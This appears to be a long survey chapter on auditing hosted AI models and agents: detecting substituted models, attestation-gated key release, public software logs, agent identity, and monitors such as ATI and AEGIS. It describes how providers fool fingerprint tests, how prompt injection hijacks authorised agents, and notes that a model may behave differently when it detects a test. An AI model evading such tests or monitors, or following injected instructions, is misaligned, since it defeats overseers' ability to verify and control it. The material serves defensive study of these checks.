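Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, and the outputs never matched exactly, even under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so two copies of a model should produce identical text. The mismatches probably come from small differences in how GPUs and serving software do the arithmetic.

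The strongest software method tested compares log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token. They can reveal quantisation, but they also vary somewhat with hardware and software. The auditor needs its own copy of the weights, which rules out proprietary models, and a provider can stop providing log probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service didn't offer them.

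### Audits of resold models

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined services that resell access to well-known models in regions where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. In late 2025 they tested eight models on each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, LLMmap, a tool that identifies models from their answers, identified a different model from the one advertised.

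It is hard to say how many of those 11 were false alarms. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried LLMmap on services they had built, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm. Fang and colleagues found that it flagged 5 of 16 genuine services, a rate that would produce seven or eight false alarms among 24. In the 2025 audit, LLMmap correctly identified all eight of the developers' own services, which supports the lower rate.

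At two of the resellers, the answers sold as GPT-5 looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But these services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that small should have done far worse, so the identification test may have detected a substitution but got the substitute wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint on all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84 per cent to about 37 per cent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The hospital would then have the right model in a configuration nobody had approved.

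Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 services on six reselling platforms, and six of the seven claimed to provide Claude models. On one platform, answers from the service sold as "Claude Opus 4.6" differed from the stored answers 48 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the real model. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a sign of inconsistency that needs further evidence, not as proof of fraud. Seven platforms sold Opus at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on only one. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that a reseller's price didn't predict how much accuracy its customers lost.

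### Substituting only some requests

A provider that swaps the model on only some requests saves less money but is harder to catch. Suppose it sends 20 per cent of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model, and the hospital asks ten independent questions. The chance that the genuine model answers all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11 per cent

The hospital therefore has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one answer from the substitute, but it still has to recognise it. If the substitute answers differently from the genuine model only 30 per cent of the time, the chance that nothing looks wrong is (1 − 0.2 × 0.3)¹⁰, or 54 per cent.

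Asking more questions improves detection, but how much depends on the substitute. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large model with answers from its quantised version. When 20 per cent came from the quantised version, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest provider. Fang and colleagues simulated mixtures of models that differed more from each other. By asking every question twice, they detected 95 per cent of substitutions once a budget model handled between 15 and 34 per cent of requests, depending on the pair. For substitutes of the same class as the genuine model, the required share was between 22 and 55 per cent.

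These tests assume that the provider can't tell test questions from ordinary ones. If it can, it can send every test question to the genuine model and always pass, however many the hospital asks. Miao and colleagues leave this problem to later work. Fang and colleagues make recognition harder by generating new questions in private and rewording them to resemble ordinary requests, but they say their test isn't secure against a provider that recognises its questions perfectly. Even if the provider is honest, the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

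An admission gate makes the problem worse because any question asked before admission is obviously a test. The hospital would do better to mix its questions in with real bookings after admitting the agent, although that would mean giving some access to an agent it hadn't finished checking.

### Imitating a fingerprint

A provider can also retrain the cheap model to answer like the expensive one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested this with pairs of small and larger models from three families. It assumed that the provider knows how the test works and the kind of questions it asks, but not the exact ones. The table shows how often each test accepted the small model as the larger one.

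| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12% | 76–95% |
| Text classifier | 7–29% | 59–71% |
| Model Equality Testing | 7–43% | 23–60% |

When a model imitated one from another family, the text classifier accepted the imitation more than 95 per cent of the time, but LLMmap accepted it at most 6 per cent of the time.

The imitation didn't make the small models more capable. The retrained 2-billion-parameter Gemma solved 9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model it imitated solved 50 per cent. Hard questions with known answers would therefore have exposed the imitation. Zhang, Li and Wang also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a small adjustment can't make a weak model match a stronger one on every possible input. But an auditor asks only a limited number of questions, and the imitation only has to work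 on questions like those.

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't try to defeat the two newer tests from Miao's and Fang's teams. Imitating several hundred wrong answers that the auditor has kept private might be harder than imitating a style, but nobody has shown that yet.

### Using the tests alongside a hardware report

If the hospital has a genuine quote containing the hash of the approved weights, it has little need to identify the model from its answers, because even a quantised copy would have a different hash. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust defence against model substitution, if model companies adopt it.

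The tests are useful where a quote proves less, such as when the scheduling agent calls an outside model company. They can also catch a forger with a stolen signing key, because the forger still has to make a cheap model answer like the approved one. They may also reveal changes that nobody measured, such as a higher temperature or shortened reasoning. Watching the agent work may not reveal a swap, as in Nguyen and Husain's simulation.

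The hospital's response to a failed test should depend on how common cheating is. Suppose it deals with 100 agents, five of which run a substitute, and its test catches 95 per cent of substitutes and wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest agents, the error rates that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured for LLMmap. On average the test flags 4.75 substitutes and 2.85 honest agents, so about 62 per cent of the flags are correct. With the false alarm rate that Fang and colleagues found for the same tool, only about 14 per cent of the flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to demand a hardware report, or records of which service handled each request, before shutting the agent out.

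## Releasing model weights and data only to an approved machine

Even with a genuine hardware report, the hospital's gate is just a program that reads a verdict and admits or rejects the agent. An intruder with a stolen administrator password could bypass that program and read the records regardless of the verdict. Attestation-gated key release makes this much harder. The owner encrypts the model weights or data, and a server called a key broker sends the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches the owner's policy. A machine that fails the check can't read the files even if it has copies of them.

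Companies sell this gate mainly to protect model weights. Suppose the hospital runs the scheduling agent in its own server room so that patient notes never leave the building. The model's developer spent millions of dollars on training and worries that a hospital administrator could copy the weights. The developer now wants the hospital's server to prove that it is an approved machine before it receives them.

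NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference design for this situation compares three ways to deploy a model. Serving it over the Internet protects the developer's weights, and running open weights on the customer's machines protects the customer's data. NVIDIA claims that the third, confidential computing, protects both. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among those using its hardware to protect weights on customers' premises.

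### How the key reaches the machine

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a release goes like this:

1. The developer builds and signs the image of a confidential virtual machine and encrypts the weights. It gives the key, with a policy for releasing it, to a key management service.
2. The hospital starts the virtual machine from that image, and the hardware measures it.
3. The verifier sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the machine's own software, all tied to the nonce.
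4. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and policy.
5. The key broker checks who is asking and what the verifier concluded.
6. The broker sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

Trustee, the open-source verifier, can also act as the broker. Its documentation page *Architecture* divides it into three main components. The Key Broker Service receives requests, the Attestation Service checks evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service supplies the approved measurements. Trustee has to run somewhere its owner trusts, outside the machine it checks. NVIDIA says that Trustee sends evidence to NVIDIA's remote verifier by default, so the developer also depends on that service.

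An exchange with Trustee takes three requests. The virtual machine first sends an opening request and receives a nonce. It then creates a new key pair and sends the public key with its evidence. If the evidence passes, Trustee returns a signed token, which the machine presents when it requests the secret. The *KBS Attestation Protocol* specifies that Trustee returns the secret encrypted.

Let *K* be the key to the weights, and let *pk* and *sk* be the machine's new public and private keys. In simplified form, the evidence contains H(nonce || *pk*), and the broker's reply is

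Enc(*pk*, *K*)

Only a machine that has *sk* can decrypt the reply and recover *K*.

Key release resists relay attacks better than a yes-or-no check because a thief who relays an approved machine's evidence receives the key *K* encrypted for that machine and can't read it. If the thief puts their own public key in the request, it won't match the hash in the evidence. The protection lasts as long as the private key *sk* stays inside the approved machine.

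A machine that has passed attestation can request more secrets during the same session without attesting again, so the broker may release a key based on evidence as old as the session.

### When one measurement differs

The Weight Custody Manifest is a draft open format for recording what a machine must prove before it gets the key. Imran Siddique described it in September 2026 in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights, lists the measurements of approved serving software and specifies the hardware evidence the broker needs. Both the developer and the custodian, the organisation that runs the broker, sign it.

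The broker stores the identity of the manifest it accepts and ignores any other. Two valid signatures alone wouldn't be enough, because a thief could write a lenient policy, sign it with two keys and send it with the request.

Siddique ran the project's public example with two requests, each answering a fresh nonce. The broker released the key when the request contained the approved measurement and refused when the measurement wasn't on the manifest's list. The evidence was synthetic and the key was a placeholder, so the run tested the policy code but not the hardware or the encrypted delivery of the key. The software also passed 91 conformance checks, which Siddique calls a self-test and not independent certification. None of the portable checks covered cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

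NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes how to test a real installation. The tester changes the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, disk image or number of processors, and the machine should then get no key. It should also get none if the GPU isn't in confidential mode, the data needed to check the evidence have expired, or the key service is down. These are the results NVIDIA expects, not measurements it has published. An outage of the key service could therefore leave the hospital unable to book patients after a restart.

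A launch measurement can fail to distinguish between programs on the same server. Many companies package their programs as containers and use Kubernetes to start them and move them between servers. In C8s, the design for confidential clusters, all the containers on a server share one launch measurement because they start after the hardware has taken it. If the hospital ran the scheduling agent and a billing program on the same server, the billing program could present the same attestation as the agent and request the model's key.

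Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that C8s also makes each program prove which container image it is running and with what settings. A program with the right image but different settings gets the encrypted files but not the key. The design in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives each pod (a small group of containers in Kubernetes) its own virtual machine.

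### What the developer and the hospital still have to trust

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* seems to weaken the company's claim to protect both sides. The design should stop the hospital's administrators from reading the weights or the virtual machine's memory. It doesn't protect against a malicious image from the developer, a flaw in the serving software, or an application that logs what users send it.

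The hospital would run the developer's software on patient notes in a virtual machine that its own administrators couldn't access. It can decide what data go in and which network connections the machine may open, but it can't see what the software does inside the machine. NVIDIA says some customers may still want a source code review, an outside audit or a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published code and check that it produces the approved measurement. A hospital should insist on at least one of these.

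The developer has the opposite problem, because its customer owns the building where the machine runs. NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks, and a customer with a forged quote would receive the key to the weights, much as the WireTap researchers received Secret's consensus seed. Discovering the forgery would end access granted by a yes-or-no gate, but the customer could still keep any weights it had already decrypted and copied.

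Whoever runs the broker can also defeat this check. NVIDIA's first step puts the key management service on the customer's premises, and NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among its exclusions. If the hospital's staff could edit the release policy, they could approve an image that copies the weights to an ordinary disk. Confidential AI puts the broker in a confidential virtual machine, which would let the developer verify the broker's attestation before giving it the key.

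### Protecting a user's data from the operator

The same method can protect the hospital when somebody else owns the hardware. Cohere, a company that develops language models, sells a deployment called Model Vault Encrypted, in which the customer's data should be unreadable to Cohere and to the host. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how it works. The confidential virtual machine creates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and includes the public key in its attestation evidence, so no broker has to hold a key. A proxy, which is a small program in the hospital's own network, checks the evidence and then encrypts each request with that public key.

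If the evidence doesn't match the policy, the proxy refuses to connect, so the patient notes never leave the hospital. On AMD machines, the proxy checks the evidence itself but relies on NVIDIA's service to check the GPU. On Intel machines, it accepts a signed token from Intel that is valid for only a few minutes.

Cohere encrypts the request itself as well as the connection, so a load balancer can forward the request without being able to read it. This avoids the problem Spina and colleagues described with devices that end a TLS connection early. Every reply comes with an attestation certificate that the hospital's software can check.

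Cohere says that software pretending to be a secure environment can't forge the evidence, but that depends on the hardware. Shen and Qin recovered the root secret from AMD's Milan processors with software alone, so a customer should ask which processors will handle its requests. Intel offers customers proof that its token service runs unmodified code, but that proof is made up of SGX quotes, which WireTap showed can be forged.

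Cohere also acknowledges that any code inside the protected machine can read the customer's data. It responds that the code is open source and builds reproducibly, so a customer can inspect the code and check that it produces the approved measurements. This is a better basis for trust than a promise if someone competent does the checking. Cohere wrote the policy and supplies both the proxy and the serving software, so a hospital that installs them all without reviewing them still depends heavily on Cohere.

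### Public logs of approved software

An operator could publish clean software for everyone and secretly sign a different version for one target. A reference value signed by the operator wouldn't reveal this, because the targeted version would also have a valid signature. A public log makes the targeted version much harder to hide.

Apple announced such a log in June 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes the company's promise to publish the software image of every production build. A user's device will send data only to a server that can attest to running software listed in the log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds that the servers must not have any privileged interface that would let Apple's staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage.

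The log has to be append-only, meaning that nobody can delete or change an old entry unnoticed. The TPM's extend calculation can produce a simple log of this kind, in which each new entry changes a single hash called the head. A researcher who saved yesterday's head can add today's entries and check that the result matches today's head. If Apple had removed an old entry, it wouldn't match. Real logs usually arrange the hashes as a tree, which lets a device confirm that an entry is in a log of a million with about 20 hashes instead of reading the whole log.

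To attack one user with a special build, Apple would have to put that build in the log, where researchers could find it. If Apple showed the user's phone one log and researchers another, the logs' heads would differ, and anyone who compared them would notice. The log can't prevent a harmful build, because a device accepts any build the log lists, whether or not anyone has examined it. Researchers may need weeks to find a flaw in a build after it goes live.

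Apple has made its Private Cloud Compute software easier to examine. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that researchers can inspect releases on a Mac, check the log's consistency, and start a release in a virtual machine to modify and debug it. Apple published source code for only some components, so researchers have to examine the rest as compiled software. Apple also pays for reports of vulnerabilities. NVIDIA says its GPUs will help expand the system, in which case outsiders would presumably have to trust NVIDIA's firmware too.

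Cohere uses a similar check for its policies. On AMD machines, the proxy installs a new policy only if its signature ties it to the project's release process and to Rekor, a public log of software signatures. Private Cloud Compute gives outsiders more to examine than most of the products here, which are described mainly by their sellers. Independent researchers such as Gu and colleagues have tested the underlying confidential hardware, but customers still need to test the release policy themselves.

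### Taking a key back

Once a key is in a machine's memory, the broker can't recall it. Suppose the developer learns at noon that its approved serving software has a flaw that exposes the weights. The developer can tell the broker to stop releasing the key, but the hospital's server received its copy that morning and can keep running. In NVIDIA's tests, disabling the key should stop the model from loading at startup. Disabling it doesn't stop a machine that has already loaded the model.

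Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating each release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. Edge AI runs on or near the equipment where the data arise, such as in a hospital. The post describes a design pattern and gives no test results. The Weight Custody Manifest similarly requires the protected machine to renew its authorisation on schedule, and to stop serving and erase the key if it misses a renewal.

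If a lease lasts *L* hours and the machine renews it every *R* hours, the machine always has at least *L* − *R* hours left and can keep running through any broker outage shorter than that. It can also keep running for up to *L* hours after the developer withdraws its approval. With a 12-hour lease renewed every 4 hours, the agent can keep running through an outage of just under 8 hours, but a withdrawn approval might not take full effect for 12 hours. A 2-hour lease renewed hourly reduces that delay to 2 hours, but an outage of little more than an hour could then stop the bookings.

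These figures depend on a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. Without one, the hospital could extend the lease by slowing the host's clock. Siddique says teams need a suitable time source, and warns that marking the key as erased in a Python program doesn't prove that it has gone from memory.

Erasing the key also doesn't help once the weights have leaked. Siddique points out that approved software that can export weights can still do so after attestation. If someone uses this to steal the weights, the developer can encrypt its next model with a new key, but it can't make the stolen copy unreadable.

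The hospital could use the same gate to release a password for its records service. A password is easier to withdraw, because the hospital can cancel it at the service itself. Microsoft advises tying such credentials to the approved machine and to particular actions, so that a thief can't use them to copy data in bulk. The scheduling agent's password, for example, might give access only to free slots.

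Some sites can't renew a lease over the Internet. Microsoft says that disconnected installations can't rely on live revocation and must verify and enforce locally. It also says that risky operations should wait if the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which doesn't sell these products, warns that working offline can delay patches and oversight. A clinic with its own broker could keep its agent running through a month offline, but the broker wouldn't receive notice of certificates revoked during that time.

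### Updates and rollback

With key release, an agent can't start after an update if the new measurements are missing from the reference values. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* therefore tells operators to record the measurements, get the policy change approved, and update the reference values before releasing production keys.

The source of the new reference value matters as well. Microsoft wants approved updates to come from a trusted build environment, and any change made on site to show up as a mismatch instead of becoming the new reference. It requires the build server to supply evidence too. An approved machine can still load a poisoned model, so the verifier should check where the files came from as well as what is running.

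NVIDIA also tells operators to keep the old values in case they need to go back. This helps if version 12 of the image crashes, because the hospital can return to version 11 and still get the key. But if version 12 fixed a flaw that exposes the weights, anyone who controls the host can start version 11, get the key and use the flaw. The developer might reasonably leave the old value on the list for two weeks after a routine update, but after a serious security fix, the developer should remove it as soon as the new version works.

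A firmware update may be impossible to reverse. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, for one family of Hopper systems, NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading servers that use confidential mode from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. A hospital should therefore try such an update on a spare server first and check that the spare still receives a test key.

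## Admitting another organisation's AI agents

So far the hospital has dealt with one scheduling company, which it knows and whose agent it can test before signing a contract. Suppose insurers, pharmacies and other clinics now send agents too, built on different software and able to call one another. A pharmacy's agent asks an insurer's agent whether a drug is covered, and the insurer's agent asks the hospital for the diagnosis. The hospital has to decide what to tell an agent that it has never tested and that is responding to another company's request.

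### What an identifier refers to

Before the hospital can check such an agent, it needs a way to refer to it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) is an early proposal to give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier and to make information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it. An investigator could then find out whom to contact after an incident.

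Otsuka and colleagues separate a model's identity from an agent's and add two more kinds of identity. A workload identity belongs to one running copy of an agent. An agent may run as thousands of copies at once, and the hospital may need to block one without blocking the rest. A delegated identity records whom the agent is acting for and what that person or organisation allowed it to do.

Each agent that passes on a permission should be able to narrow it but never widen it. If a patient lets the pharmacy's agent check cover for one prescription, the insurer's agent shouldn't be able to use that permission to read the patient's whole file. OAuth 2.0, a common web standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf, handles a single hand-over well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of hand-overs.

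According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If five agents share one key, the hospital can't tell which of them opened a patient's notes, and cancelling the key stops all five.

### One request through Agent Trust Infrastructure

Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), by Nguyen and Husain, gives each organisation its own certificate authority and a checkpoint in front of its agents. They tested it on eight simulated organisations that resemble universities. Each has agents for admissions, financial aid, student records and advising, plus a liaison agent that deals with other organisations.

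In one of their examples, Organisation 1 asks Organisation 2 to mark a student as having graduated. The two have exchanged their authorities' public keys in advance and share nothing else. In the design, Organisation 2's checkpoint handles the request like this:

1. It checks identity. Organisation 1's agent has signed the request with its private key, and its identifier is a hash of the matching public key, so it can't simply choose another agent's identifier. The checkpoint refuses any request that arrives without a key.
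2. It checks the certificate. Organisation 1's authority must have issued it for this identifier, it must not have expired, and Organisation 2 must not have revoked its partner. Each authority may vouch only for its own organisation, so a thief who took over one clinic's authority couldn't issue certificates in an insurer's name.
3. It checks the configuration. The running model, a chosen tool and a hash of the system prompt must match the approved versions. In this example, the checkpoint checks Organisation 2's own agent, which is about to answer.
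4. It checks permissions each time that agent reads or writes a database. Outside requests may read records but never write them. The checkpoint also refuses to process the same transaction twice, and it stops the financial aid office from returning more than one record at a time.
5. It logs each allowed action, with the requesting agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's input. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, and the organisation signs it.

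In a run without ATI, Organisation 2's agent saved the change. With ATI, the request got as far as the fourth check, which blocked the agent when it tried to write to the database.

### Which attacks the checks stopped

Nguyen and Husain ran 14 kinds of attack on five models. They worded each attack in five ways and tried each wording three times on each model, for 75 planned trials per attack. They started with no checks and added them one at a time. Five judge models voted on whether each attack had been stopped. As Nguyen and Husain added checks, the overall share of attacks judged to have been stopped rose from 43 to 84 per cent.

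| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks | Check responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Certificate from an unknown authority | 53% | 100% | Certificate |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% | Certificate |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Certificate |
| Authority vouching for another organisation | 75% | 100% | Certificate |
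| Replaced model | 0% | 100% | Configuration |
| Tampered tool | 79% | 100% | Configuration |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% | Configuration |
| Repeated transaction | 15% | 75% | Permission |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% | Permission |
| Agent told to leak another office's data | 44% | 67% | None |
| Insider's bulk export | 96% | 81% | None |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | None |
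| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% | None |

The overall figure depends heavily on which attacks are in the list. The average rose from 37.5 to 94.6 per cent for the first ten attacks, and from 55.5 to 58 per cent for the last four. The second rise is well within the noise, since rates that no check should have affected moved by 10 to 25 points between runs. If the list had included ten more kinds of prompt injection with the same result, the final figure would have been about 71 per cent instead of 84.

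When no check applies, the outcome depends on whether the model resists the prompt injection. Two of the five models never did, and another did 93 per cent of the time. Most of the five are small models from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. The choice of model hardly affects the configuration check, because ordinary code compares the values before the model runs.

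The permission rules stopped only about three-quarters of the attacks they were written for, because a rule works only if the agent makes the exact call the rule describes. For instance, some models left the transaction number out of the record they wrote, so the rule against repeats had nothing to match. The result for compromised partners also holds only if somebody has discovered the compromise and revoked the partner. A hospital that hadn't heard about the compromise would still accept the partner's requests.

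In the last attack, a single request reads private data from two offices and combines them into one profile. A legitimate task can look exactly the same, so ATI flags the request in its log and lets it through. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the general problem, in which steps that are each authorised can add up to a result that nobody approved.

Some of the figures are less reliable than they appear in the table. For expired certificates, authorities vouching for others and altered prompts, Nguyen and Husain ran trials only without checks and at the step that stops the attack, then inferred the other results. Without checks, errors left 72 usable trials for each of the two certificate attacks and 67 for altered prompts. For the 11 attacks they ran at every step, the share stopped rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Some early trials on three of the models may have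 been scored on empty replies, which makes the starting figures uncertain. The judges agreed on 96 per cent of their votes, but four of the five were also models being tested.

The checks did little harm to ordinary work. Agents completed 82 of 90 harmless tasks without ATI and 83 with it. All the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds. The configuration check took 0.2 microseconds of that, timed without the prompt's hash. It only compared values already in memory, and a hardware quote takes far longer.

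### Whose configuration, and who approved it

Nguyen and Husain present ATI as a way for the receiving organisation to check what the caller is running, and they released a software package built to do this. The caller's own certificate authority can write the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request must then carry a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares that report with the token.

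The experiments used a separate simulation instead of that package. The simulation checked the configuration of the first agent that a request reached, so the rise from 0 to 100 per cent for replaced models doesn't show how well a hospital would detect a replaced model at the pharmacy. All eight organisations also ran inside one process, where no untrusted machine could send a false report.

Further along the chain, when one organisation's liaison passed a request to another, the simulation's only entry check was whether the partner had been revoked. In the pharmacy example, the insurer's agent could therefore be running any model by the time it asked for the diagnosis. Nguyen and Husain say a real deployment should repeat the checks at every step.

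The package also has the old problem of the lying endpoint, because the caller's host writes the report.

Even if the host is honest, it still matters who approved the configuration. In ATI, the caller's organisation does. If an insurer approves a prompt that tells its agent to collect as many diagnoses as it can, the agent will match its token, and the hospital will learn only that the agent is running the configuration the insurer approved.

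The hospital could keep its own list instead. If 40 partners each update their agents twice a month, its staff would need to review 80 changes a month, and they would probably approve most of them unread. A shared registry could review each change once for everyone. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination*, a specification for agents that work together, takes this approach, treating an agent's claims about itself as information only and preferring endorsements backed by a registry. The hospital would then depend on how carefully the registry examines what it endorses.

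ATI's log also misses some tampering. It shows whether someone has edited an entry or deleted one from the middle, but not whether someone has deleted the most recent entries, because nothing records how long the log should be. Anyone who holds the organisation's signing key could also replace the whole log with a forged one. A hospital investigating a leak would want a copy of the log somewhere its partner couldn't reach.

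### Taking the report out of the host's hands

The obvious remedy for forged reports from a host is to generate the reports in hardware. Kurtz and Krawiecka include hardware-rooted attestation of agents in their framework for governing machine identities. If the insurer's agent ran in a confidential virtual machine, the insurer's administrators could no longer change the report by editing a program on the host.

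*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform for this purpose. Omega nests one layer of confidential execution inside another to keep different customers' agents apart on a shared cloud. Its attestation service and trusted boot process are meant to support cases where several parties have to rely on the same agent. The hospital is in this position because the insurer, the pharmacy and the cloud provider each have some control over what happens to the diagnosis.

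A confidential virtual machine protects only what runs inside it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, places external tools outside the trusted boundary. According to the survey, the security of agents working together from separate protected machines also depends on how they share data and on authenticated channels for passing on tasks.

The survey also points out that evidence is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret it. A small clinic that receives a genuine quote with an unfamiliar hash still has to find out what software the hash identifies and who has examined that software.

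*Binding Agent ID* (2025), by Lin, Zhang and colleagues, replaces the hardware's signature with a mathematical proof. The agent's program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that the program carried out a given computation. A verifier can check the proof without repeating the computation. The program serves as the agent's identity, and a biometric check ties it to the person who operates it. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and consider the approach practical.

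This would remove the need to trust a chip maker's keys, which is attractive after attacks that cost less than $1,000. But if an agent sends its text to an outside model company, the proof presumably covers only the program that made the call and doesn't show which model replied.

### Checking what the agent does

A prompt injection changes nothing that these gates measure. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) start from the problem of the "hijacked authorized agent", which has valid credentials and permission for everything it touches but is following an attacker's instructions. Their system, AEGIS, compares an agent's actions with the job it was given. It is meant for research supercomputers, where many users' jobs share storage and machines.

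Each agent gets a signed profile tied to its job number. The profile lists the files it may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. It also states whether the agent may share data with other agents. The operators can write the profile themselves, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task description.

A monitor in the operating system's kernel then records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, contacts an address, sends data or starts a program. AEGIS signs these observations and sends them to a central verifier every second. It slows the agent down for a minor breach, and for worse ones it cuts off shared storage, suspends the job, or ends it and cancels the agent's credentials.

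If the hospital ran its scheduling agent this way, the profile could allow it to read free slots and write bookings. The model might still follow an instruction in a booking note to copy other patients' records. But the agent would have to open files outside its profile to do so, and the verifier would detect this within about a second.

Li and colleagues tried four attacks:

- They hid instructions in shared data.
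- They left instructions in a folder used by another job on the same machine.
- They compromised one of the agent's tools.
- They had one agent leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

AEGIS caught each attack in all three trials. The median delay was half a second, because reports came once a second and the researchers launched each attack midway between two of them. With reports every tenth of a second, the delay fell to 0.05 seconds, while the verifier's processor use rose from about 0.04 to 0.44 per cent. Monitoring also slowed the monitored operations. A test that only read files took 28 per cent longer, though normal jobs would slow down much less.

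The agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes by the time AEGIS detected them. A real attacker sending 10 megabytes a second could take 5 megabytes in half a second, or about 1,000 patient notes of 5 kilobytes each. AEGIS limits the damage from a large theft, but a small one could be over before the first report.

Four attacks are also very few, and the people who wrote the rules also chose the attacks. Li and colleagues ran further tests on fixed sequences of recorded actions, in which AEGIS caught all four attacks and simpler defences caught at most two. AEGIS needed an optional list of known injection phrases to catch all four. With that list off, which is the default, it missed the compromised tool. A profile that only restricted file paths caught none of the attacks.

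None of 42 harmless actions set off an alarm. If those actions were independent, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. At 500 bookings a day, with one monitored action each, a 7 per cent rate would mean 35 false alarms daily.

The profile determines what AEGIS can detect. An agent that books every free slot for one patient might not break any rule about files or addresses. In Nguyen and Husain's prompt injection test, the hidden instruction told the agent to include an attacker's code word in its output. AEGIS might also miss that, because the agent can comply without opening or contacting anything forbidden. Li and colleagues recommend that people review the profiles wherever the stakes are high.

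AEGIS also trusts the kernel, the monitor on each machine and the scheduler that runs the jobs. This is reasonable on a supercomputer whose owner controls all three, and would be reasonable at the hospital if the agent ran on the hospital's own servers. But the insurer's agent runs on the insurer's machines, where the insurer's staff could alter the monitor. The hospital would have to rely on rules at its own records service, like ATI's permission checks, or ask for a monitor inside a protected virtual machine. The standards for the second option are still early. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established but continuous attestation of running systems as "largely undefined".

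### TRACE, a signed record of what ran

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a common format for evidence about an agent's work. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, originated it. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body in Abu Dhabi, helped develop it. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation, which would provide neutral governance.

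The project page *TRACE v0.1* describes a record that identifies the agent, its model (with a hash of the weights) and the hardware platform (with its measurement). The record also includes a hash of the policy that applied, whether the software was enforcing that policy, the sensitivity of the data, the number of tool calls, a hash of their transcript and a verifier's verdict. The first version supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. Anyone can check a record without contacting its issuer, and a public registry that only accepts additions can hold a reference to it.

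A complete record includes a transcript of tool calls, so it can't exist until the agent has started work. Before admitting an agent, the hospital could instead ask the insurer for last month's records and look for sessions in which the policy was switched off. The insurer could leave those sessions out unless a rule required it to register every session. The hospital would also need the transcripts themselves, because a hash and a count of three calls don't show which tools the agent used.

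The hospital should also ask who supplied each value. The project's example record names a Claude model from Anthropic and gives a hash of its weights. A company that uses the model over the Internet never has the weights, so it can't compute the hash itself. If the agent's operator copied the hash, the hardware's signature would show only that the operator's software had reported it.

Even if every value is accurate, the record doesn't show whether the agent's decisions were good. Jin and colleagues gave a similar warning about their proof that a safety filter had run.

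The format's June 2026 version was a developer preview that might still change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the software in ten weeks, but automated systems can download a package many times, so the number doesn't show how many organisations use it.

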